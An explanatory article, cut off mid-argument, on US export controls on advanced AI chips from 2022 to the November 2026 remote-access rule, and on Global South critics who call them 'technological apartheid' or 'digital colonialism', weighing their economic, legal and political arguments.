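# Global South critiques of AI chip export controls

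## What are AI chip controls, and which developing countries do they reach?

AI chip controls are United States rules that require sellers to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial-intelligence processors to certain countries and companies. The US government introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's military use of AI. It has revised them repeatedly since, and several revisions added countries that have little to do with the US-China rivalry. Governments, scholars and diplomats from the Global South (developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) object that the controls keep poorer countries dependent on foreign technology and hold back their development. Some call this "technological apartheid" or "digital colonialism". How well the criticism applies depends partly on who needs a licence and for what, and those requirements changed as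 recently as 19 November 2026.

### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. It performs a very large number of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point for these chips. Data-centre operators connect hundreds or thousands of them, and the resulting computing power is called compute.

Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. During training, computers adjust a model's billions of numerical parameters over weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. A single answer takes little compute, but a service with millions of users needs many chips around the clock. The same chips can do both jobs, so a limit on chips affects both.

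To decide which chips to control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

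An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, which is why the formula includes bit length. Since 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance for their area. Ordinary phone and laptop processors are far below both.

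An export control is a rule that forbids selling or passing on a product abroad without a government licence. For US controls on chips, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the buyer, the destination and the use. BIS can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it, and its decision depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application individually. The licence requirement still applies after the first sale, when a chip is reexported from one foreign country to another or transferred within one.

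Most of these chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Washington controls them there through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip designers around the world rely on American design software, and every leading chip factory uses American machines. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need the same permission as one from California, even if a company outside the United States designed the chip. In October 2023, for example, BIS added 13 Chinese entities to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that may receive US technology only under licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More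 Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries anywhere then needed a licence to ship chips to them.

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

The first rule, dated 7 October 2022, restricted advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It targeted China, which BIS argued was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. The rule covered chips that met thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data, and Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower links.

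BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also extended the controls to more countries, arguing that controlled chips could reach China through other countries. For the expansion, it used three existing lists in its regulations: country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). BIS had not designed any of these lists with AI in mind. D:5 follows State Department decisions about weapons and includes Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan as well as China. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for D:5 countries and Macau, and reviewed applications for the others more leniently.

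The 2023 rules contained a second test, based on ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell controlled chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The test applies wherever the buyer is located, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Nairobi needs a licence.

Then, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the parameters of certain closed AI models. It required a licence for advanced chips to every destination and sorted countries into three tiers:

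- **First tier:** the United States and 18 close allies and partners, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, with almost unrestricted access. No developing country was among them, unless one counts Taiwan or South Korea.
- **Second tier:** most of the world, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia. Each country had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 together, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it.
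- **Third tier:** D:5 countries and Macau, where the presumption of denial stayed in place.

Companies could also apply for a trusted status that exempted their purchases from the national cap. The terms favoured large cloud companies from first-tier countries, which could then build in second-tier countries as long as they kept no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one such country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the official aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors. Others who were willing to accept safety and security conditions would still get the best American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them.

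Exporters never had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were to apply to them from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future". The Trump administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. The second reason is close to what critics in those countries had been arguing.

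The announcement left the law unclear for 18 months. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the list of country groups with a single worldwide requirement, and BIS had now stopped enforcing that requirement without restoring the list. Exporters could not be sure which rules still applied to countries such as Egypt or Vietnam.

Meanwhile, the administration loosened its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and production for China may not displace orders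 from American users. The buyer must screen its own customers to stop unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The change applied only to China and Macau, so it did not help an application to send the same chip to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on the ownership test, telling exporters that the pause in enforcement had never covered sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The licence requirement for those sales was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and remained in force. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements dating from 2023 and that BIS would enforce them "to safeguard critical American technology". The practical question was whether Chinese AI companies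 had been buying high-end chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concluded that sellers cannot judge by location alone whether a buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates needs a licence.

### The November 2026 rule

These rules did not cover renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 could lawfully use one in a Malaysian data centre, as long as someone else owned the chip.

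The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end that. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once and the public comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for comments. Its authorship is unusual. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, under an executive order.)

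Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster point out that an operator cannot avoid this threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS adds up the compute of data centres that share work as one network. The rule also covers customers an operator takes on after buying the chips. If a data centre in Kenya buys chips for local use and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence at that point.

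BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS believes they do not pose the same threat to national security.

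The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Its background section refers to "training or running" them, so the purpose also covers inference. The section cites military and intelligence uses such as better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

This part treats all D:5 countries alike, so a Sudanese or Zimbabwean company faces the same threshold abroad as Alibaba. But hardly any company from the poorest D:5 countries rents hundreds of H100s, so the burden falls on Chinese customers and on the data centres that had hoped for their business, many of which are in developing countries.

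The second part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company. BIS describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up with someone barred from buying them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

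The reasons for including the four Southeast Asian countries are easy to infer. The region has a booming data-centre industry, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the measure as closing a loophole that Chinese firms were using. US officials also suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule gives no reason for listing the country, and the most likely explanation is a data-centre project for TikTok under construction at the port of Pecém. If that inference is right, a single project with a Chinese-founded tenant has put a country of more than 200 million people under a licence requirement.

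The exemption for American companies is important to the arguments about dependence because it makes foreign-owned capacity easier to build than domestic capacity. Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, need no licence for chips in the five countries, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company or the Brazilian state has to apply for one. BIS is concerned about diversion and evidently trusts American owners to prevent it.

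The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, so ending the tiers did not weaken US control over chips made in Taiwan.

Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. They have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This will affect a Malaysian or Brazilian start-up that wants TSMC to make an advanced processor it has designed, even if the start-up never buys from Nvidia.

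**Penalties for governments.** BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. This gives governments outside the five a reason to police Chinese tenants on Washington's behalf. Several governments have already reacted to the rule.

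### Which countries need a licence

The summary below shows the position in December 2026. It uses the country groups of early 2025, with one later change: Cambodia left D:5 on 3 February 2026, after the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia*, 2026). Group membership shifts, so an exporter would need to check the current list for any one country. The Gulf monarchies and Singapore are rich, but they belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus at the United Nations.

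| Developing countries | Licence for advanced AI chips now? | Position under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe | Yes, as D:5 countries. Their companies also need one abroad. | Third tier: licence, with a presumption of denial |
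| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Cambodia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | Yes, as D:1 countries | Second tier: licence and national cap (Cambodia: third tier) |
| Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Yemen | Yes, as D:4 countries | Second tier: licence and national cap |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, by name, except for US-headquartered companies | Second tier: licence and national cap |
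| Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru, Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and most others in Africa and Latin America | No general requirement | Second tier: licence and national cap |

Cambodia was in both D:1 and D:5, so leaving D:5 does not by itself exempt shipments to the country from the licence requirement. But shipments to Cambodian companies in other countries no longer need a licence just because the companies are Cambodian.

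The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for large purchases by every country in the last row of the table and set a national cap for each. Nobody ever had to comply with that rule, so Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa have never faced an enforced general licence requirement for AI chips. A critic who writes in 2026 that American export controls keep the H100 out of Lagos is describing either a plan that Washington dropped or an obstacle other than the controls.

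Some buyers need a licence even in countries in the last row. A buyer in Lagos whose parent company is Chinese needs one, and so does a Lagos data centre that wants to rent a large block of chips to such a buyer. Buyers on the Entity List need a licence in every country. The Secretary of Commerce can also move any country from the last row to the row above without a new arms embargo or a finding about missiles, as happened to Brazil within a single document in November.

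## Where do the terms "technological apartheid" and "digital colonialism" come from?

Both phrases are older than the AI chip controls. "Apartheid" entered disputes over technology largely through India's quarrel with the nuclear powers. "Digital colonialism" became known through academic writing on American technology companies. Commentators have since applied both to AI, but few seem to have used either to describe the chip controls themselves.

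### Apartheid as a charge against nuclear rules

Apartheid was South Africa's system of racial rule from 1948 to the early 1990s. The state assigned everyone to a racial category, which determined where they could live and whether they could vote. Indian diplomats and writers adopted the word because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all its other members to not acquiring nuclear weapons. India never signed the treaty, and it carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998.

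Jaswant Singh (1998), then senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to India's prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that most of the world's powerful countries had the protection of a nuclear deterrent, either their own or an ally's, while southern Asia and Africa did not. He called these differing standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". In his view, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made this division permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He also objected that the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests could not take effect without India's signature, although India had already explained why it would not sign.

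In February of the same year, *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, had already accused Washington of "nuclear apartheid" over its sanctions on Pakistan. Not everyone in the region accepted Singh's version. The magazine Himal Southasian listed the fight against nuclear apartheid among the excuses of "the bomb's apologists". Singh called for universal disarmament, but he also announced, under the heading "Join the Club", that India was now a nuclear-weapon state, which left the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in place.

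Singh was attacking treaties and did not discuss export licences or computers, but other Indian writers made that connection. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. Supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export controls. Goswami (2026) recounts this history in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, written for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. "Technology denial", a milder term than "apartheid", covers controls on nuclear, space and computing technology, and Goswami extends it to today's chips.

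At least one Indian publication has used the word "apartheid" for export controls. In 2016 India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports. The magazine Swarajya declared that "the systematic apartheid against India has come to an end". It added that the change came only after India had shown it could build the denied technologies itself.

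### The Cray supercomputer

The best-known case of India being denied computing technology involved a supercomputer made by the American company Cray. India wanted at least two of the machines to forecast the summer monsoon. American officials worried that the technology could reach the Soviet Union, and a computer that predicts weather can also help design nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock before negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards.

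In October 1987 the two governments settled on a weaker machine. India had asked for the dual-processor XMP-24 but was cleared to buy the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Washington had previously allowed sales of that model only to Western allies and an American-Arabian oil company.

Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the computer stayed under direct American security at a forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research. The Indian press complained of "American highhandedness" after aeronautical engineers were refused time on the machine, according to a news report reproduced by the website Cray History (2021). India later gave up on buying a second Cray because it would not agree to Washington's condition that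 company representatives be on site to make sure nobody used the machine for weapons work.

Indian ministers were restrained in public. In November 1987, a member of parliament asked why India had bought an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, answered that the XMP-24 was "not considered releasable" and that the smaller XMP-14 met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

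The Cray dispute resembles the AI chip controls much more closely than the nuclear treaties do. American officials set a ceiling on computing power, as BIS now does with its TPP threshold, and set conditions on who could use the machine. They also feared that a computer bought for civilian use would be diverted. The Cairro Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on chip controls and global justice, opens with the case. The word "apartheid", however, comes from India's separate grievance over the nuclear treaties, and the two disputes are easily confused.

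### Digital colonialism and data colonialism

The scholar Michael Kwet did much to establish the term "digital colonialism" with a 2019 article of that name in the journal *Race & Class*. Using South Africa as his case study, he argued that American corporations dominate poorer countries by controlling the software, hardware and networks on which digital life depends. That control lets them collect rent, such as licence fees, gather data on users, and influence politics and culture. It also helps American intelligence agencies carry out surveillance. Kwet's concern about hardware was that American firms owned it and everyone else depended on them.

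"Data colonialism" is a narrower idea in that it concerns only data, but broader in that it isn't tied to particular regions. Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communications scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, developed it in an article and in their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that historical colonialism appropriated land, resources and labour, and that companies now appropriate human life by recording it as data from which they can profit. They use "colonialism" literally, defining it by its function, which is appropriation, and accept that the new kind lacks much of the old kind's violence. Phone users in Ohio are a source of data just as those in Accra are, and Chinese companies extract it as well as American ones.

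Both concepts predate the first chip controls by about three years, and writers on AI have mostly kept to the original meanings. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* treats AI as "a form of digital colonialism" because of labour exploitation, environmental damage and the concentration of wealth. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026), by an international relations student in Islamabad, names Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as successors to the East India Company, which once governed much of India. The article objects to foreign firms owning the infrastructure and taking the data, not to Washington's licensing policy.

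### Who has applied the phrases to chips?

Few English-language sources clearly call chip restrictions "technological apartheid". *US policy of 'technological apartheid' could lead to a new dark age* (Jones, 2022), an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, did so in June 2022, four months before the first AI chip controls. It was about the semiconductors that Western countries were withholding from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Jones took the analogy further than most, comparing the targets to "Bantustans", the territories to which South Africa assigned its Black population, and he counted "all the countries of the developing world" among the victims. He was a fellow of an institute at Renmin University in Beijing and was writing for a Chinese state outlet, so his article is poor evidence of what developing countries' governments think.

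More recently, the British Kenyan writer hamzaegal1 gave "technological apartheid" a different target, defining it in *The Algorithm is the Latest Border* (2026) as the systematic separation of people according to their relationship to technology. Some own AI and profit from it, while others mine the minerals it requires or are classified by it. This definition is close to what Kwet calls digital colonialism, which suggests that writers now use both labels loosely.

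The closest link between "digital colonialism" and the chip controls is in *An Open Door*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It warns that developing countries risk "a new cycle of digital colonialism" if they cannot adapt AI models or build their own. Later in the same paragraph, it warns that the side effects of American export controls could stop them from building their own systems. The paper does not call the controls colonial, and one of the risks it raises is that developing countries will turn to China.

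Critics who examine the controls in detail tend to use other terms. The Cairo Review writes of "silicon borders". Khalid (2026), in *Open source ecosystems defeat Washington's attempts at technological partition*, uses "partition" for a draft American letter that would make countries choose between US-led and Chinese AI partnerships. A common complaint is that affected countries lack a voice. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) observes that countries like India are affected by American chip policy "but have no say in it", and Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, makes a similar point about AI governance in general. ORF America, a think tank with Indian roots, accused the drafters of the AI Diffusion Rule of "unchecked paranoia", though it found the earlier controls on China understandable.

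Officials use milder language still. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 spoke of equal access and a digital divide. President Xi Jinping called there for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance", according to the Pakistani newspaper essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026). China's stronger expressions include a warning against a "new historical injustice", quoted in Spanish in *La disputa global por la justicia tecnológica* (Gutiérrez, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times prefers "technological hegemony". Governments that hope to get American chips have an obvious reason not to accuse Washington of apartheid, so their restraint does not prove that they think the controls are fair.

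### Does "apartheid" fit?

The controls most closely resemble apartheid in their ownership test, under which a Sudanese firm is still treated as Sudanese in Nairobi, regardless of its conduct. The exemption for American companies in Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries also distinguishes by nationality.

The lack of consent also fits these terms. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), the Indian law student Shivam Kumar describes the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule as a system built "without the consent of those being sorted". BIS accepted public comments on the rule, but Kumar argues that foreign governments had no real chance to contest its premises and no international forum for appeal. He compares the tiers with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chip rules arguably had less consent than the treaty, since about 190 states joined it and no second-tier country agreed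 to its tier.

The differences are larger, though. South Africa classified people by race and ruled the people it classified. BIS sorts countries and companies, and it placed Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier. Kumar himself finds that the hierarchy follows alignment with the United States, which governments can change. Countries also move between categories, as Cambodia did. The exclusion is also partial, since most African and Latin American countries face no general licence requirement, and those that do can apply for licences or rent chips abroad, subject to conditions. Apartheid affected almost every part of a person's life, whereas these controls restrict one class of product, however important it may become.

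### Does "colonialism" fit?

Chip controls resemble colonialism most clearly in that they impose rule from outside. The foreign direct product rule binds Taiwanese factories and Malaysian buyers, who have no vote in the United States. The essay on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, describes a similar relationship, in which the expertise Pakistan received was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". But this power over a supply falls well short of governing a country.

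Extraction is harder to find in the controls, since BIS does not take data, minerals or labour out of a country by refusing a licence. Withholding technology does have colonial precedents, such as Britain's 1750 ban on new steel furnaces in its American colonies. The better case for extraction is that the exemption for American companies may leave more customers paying rent to American cloud providers. Such rent is central to Kwet's theory and is one reason critics connect the controls with dependence.

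Kwet objected to poor countries running on American technology, while critics of export controls object that these countries cannot get enough of it. The slogans obscure this tension. Lifting every restriction would let a Nigerian data centre fill its racks with Nvidia processors, which would resolve the second complaint but, on Kwet's account, probably worsen the first. Anyone who calls the controls digital colonialism should therefore explain which problem they want to solve.

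### Do the labels exaggerate?

One objection is that both terms exaggerate. Apartheid is a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court, and colonial rule killed and dispossessed people on an enormous scale. A delayed shipment of processors is not comparable. Condemning the whole system with one word also obscures the distinction ORF America wanted to draw between the 2022 controls on China and the worldwide caps of 2025. It obscures differences between countries too, since Sudan faces far tighter controls than Nigeria.

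Defenders reply that the terms describe a structure, not anyone's motives. *The Algorithm is the Latest Border* denies that the histories are identical and speaks of "a structure of separation". TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* makes a related argument without using either term. It argues that AI inequality now depends on who can produce the technology, which user counts don't measure. The Cairo Review adds that restrictions aimed at China can still put developing countries at an unfair disadvantage.

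This reply works better for colonialism than for apartheid. Couldry and Mejias define colonialism by what it does, so a critic who follows them need not show that anyone in Washington wants to subordinate Brazil. The legal definition of apartheid, however, requires both domination by a racial group and an intention to maintain it. A critic can drop both requirements and keep the word as a metaphor for sorting countries without their consent, but Kumar's word, "hierarchy", would then express the same accusation and be much easier to defend.

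## Why do critics say that restricting chips entrenches dependence?

Critics make three separate arguments that chip controls keep poorer countries dependent, and they often conflate them. The first concerns money and skills, the second international law, and the third political power. Refuting one may not refute the others.

### The economic argument

No single critic states this argument in full. Several writers supply parts of it, and together the parts run as follows:

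1. Companies and public bodies that have no compute of their own must rent it, mostly from American cloud companies.
2. Chip controls make it harder for some of them to buy chips, which pushes them towards renting.
3. Whoever owns the compute keeps the profits, trains the engineers who run it and has the upper hand in negotiating prices and terms.
4. Those advantages compound, because owners can put their profits and experience into the next round of investment.
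5. Chip controls therefore widen the gap between countries that own compute and countries that rent it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of controls based on compute, argues that compute thresholds become a barrier to local innovation and force poorer countries to depend on software and infrastructure services from richer ones. It calls this "enforced technological underdevelopment". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about restrictions on AI models. It predicts that if governments severely restrict access without offering an alternative, countries will depend more on foreign clouds, more people will use AI through informal channels, and demand will shift to suppliers outside Western regulation.

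Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) gives the most detailed account of profits and bargaining power. It argues that the AI Diffusion Rule would create an artificial shortage of chips in about 150 countries and let a few approved American companies ration the supply. Those companies would profit from higher prices and use their closeness to regulators to keep newcomers out. Exporters never had to comply with the rule, so nobody knows whether prices would have risen. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule is better evidence because it is in force and puts their local competitors at a disadvantage.

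The Cairo Review argues that these advantages compound because AI infrastructure tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. Building a data centre and training a model cost a great deal, but serving each extra user costs little. Users also generate data, which improves the model and attracts more users. This reasoning fits OpenAI or Google much better than it fits a company that rents out chips. A Malaysian data-centre operator gains some economies of scale from buying more processors, but it doesn't get a better model from its customers' data. The Cairo Review also expects the market for smaller models to stay fairly competitive. The argument that advantages compound is therefore plausible for countries that want to train frontier models, but weaker for those that want to host AI services.

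A wider gap may also be unfair. The Cairo Review draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part. His example is strict intellectual-property rules, which may be fair among rich countries but deny developing countries the chance of a fair gain. By analogy, a chip rule that Washington wrote with China in mind can still be unfair to a country outside the dispute.

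#### Renting can be the better choice

Defenders of the controls can reply that renting compute is often cheaper than owning it, and that many companies in rich countries rent too. The poorest countries also face obstacles that an export licence wouldn't remove. TRENDS Research & Advisory describes these as mainly material, such as unreliable electricity, poor connectivity and shortages of technicians and capital. CSIS adds that money a government spends on AI cannot go toward servicing its debts or improving public services. Adapting an existing open model costs far less than building a new one, so a country can do useful work with a modest amount of rented compute.

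Owning chips does not end dependence either. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that even Taiwan's leading foundries rely on foreign equipment, software, materials and customers. A Ghanaian data centre full of Nvidia processors would still need Nvidia's software and, in a few years, Nvidia's next processor. *Sovereign AI* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that AI's nature "resists enclosure". On this view, a country cannot eliminate its dependence on others and should manage it instead.

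These points show that renting isn't harmful in itself, but they don't resolve the complaint of a buyer who has the money, electricity and engineers and still can't get the chips. Such a buyer also loses bargaining power with cloud companies, because it can't credibly threaten to build its own data centre if it can't be sure of getting a licence. The economic argument is therefore strongest for middle-income countries that need licences, such as Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam. It is much weaker for Senegal or Ghana, where American law doesn't generally require a licence to sell an H100 to a local buyer.

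### The legal argument

Shivam Kumar makes the fullest legal case in his June 2026 essay for Völkerrechtsblog. He leaves open whether the controls are good policy and accepts that they may serve legitimate security interests. His objection is to the way one state has set them up:

1. All states are legally equal, under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, and each may chart its own economic future. The 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development also recognises a right to development.
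2. Advanced compute is becoming part of the infrastructure on which economic development depends.
3. The United States alone decides which countries may have it, by its own security preferences, and the countries it sorts have no real say in the criteria.
4. Those countries have no right to an explanation, no avenue of appeal and no international forum in which to contest their classification.
5. The system therefore undermines sovereign equality, and an executive order can in effect cancel the right to development.

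Kumar wrote about the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which he believed Washington had formally rescinded in May 2025. The tiers were actually removed in November 2026. His main example no longer applies, but his reasoning applies equally to the five countries that BIS named in the new rule.

#### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the natural place to test whether the controls are legal. Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids export restrictions and requires members to treat one another alike. Article XXI exempts measures that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations.

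The United States holds that each state judges for itself whether the Article XXI exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, finding that the article is not entirely "self-judging". But the panel left the state that invokes the exception a lot of discretion, and Kumar notes that no panel has yet applied the treaty to controls on AI chips.

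His claim that affected countries have no forum is slightly too strong, but close to right in practice. China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and Brazil could do the same. But the WTO's Appellate Body has no members, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the case indefinitely by appealing. Brazil would also be suing the government that decides its licence applications.

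#### States may control their own exports

The strongest legal reply starts from the same principle as Kumar, that states are sovereign equals. If they are, the United States is as free as any other state to decide what leaves its territory, and Kumar concedes that international law limits this right only modestly. Equality under the Charter means equal legal standing and doesn't oblige a state to sell the same goods to everyone. Governments routinely distinguish between countries when they sell weapons or issue visas.

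The 1986 Declaration does little to change this. It is a General Assembly resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty does, and the United States cast the only vote against it. Kumar himself observes that it has not stopped arrangements that effectively cancel the right it protects. The argument therefore probably fails as a claim that the controls break existing law.

The foreign direct product rule extends the controls beyond American exports. It can apply when a Taiwanese factory ships a processor to Malaysia, even though nothing leaves American territory. A country's right to control its own exports does not obviously cover that shipment, so this part of the criticism stands. Kumar argues that foreign companies have no international obligation to comply, but do so because exclusion from the American market would ruin them.

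#### Any criteria would sort countries too

Kumar acknowledges another difficulty in his own argument. He objects to a system that sorts countries without their consent, but any replacement with published criteria and a right of review would also sort them, and powerful states would still have the most influence over what counts as a principled criterion. He says this complicates the case for reform but does not defeat it, and cites a precedent. CoCom, a Cold War bloc's export control committee, gave the states it affected no part in its decisions. Its 1996 successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, brought in more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly.

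The Wassenaar precedent is less encouraging than Kumar suggests. Wassenaar works by consensus, so wider participation gave more states a veto as well as a say. Kumar reports elsewhere in the essay that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips there since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That is partly why the United States now acts alone or with a few allies.

After the concession, a modest demand remains that a state which sorts others should publish its reasons and let them respond. The November 2026 rule does badly by this standard because it gives no reason for listing Brazil and bound exporters before anyone could comment. The demand doesn't depend on the Declaration or the WTO. The Cairo Review offers a moral basis for it, drawing on the philosopher Laura Valentini's argument that people who live under a coercive economic system are owed a justification they could accept.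 That seems to me the right basis, though it makes Kumar's best point ethical rather than legal.

### The political argument

Access that a supplier can withdraw gives that supplier influence, even if it never withdraws anything. In steps:

1. Governments, banks, hospitals and armies rely more and more on AI, and so on compute.
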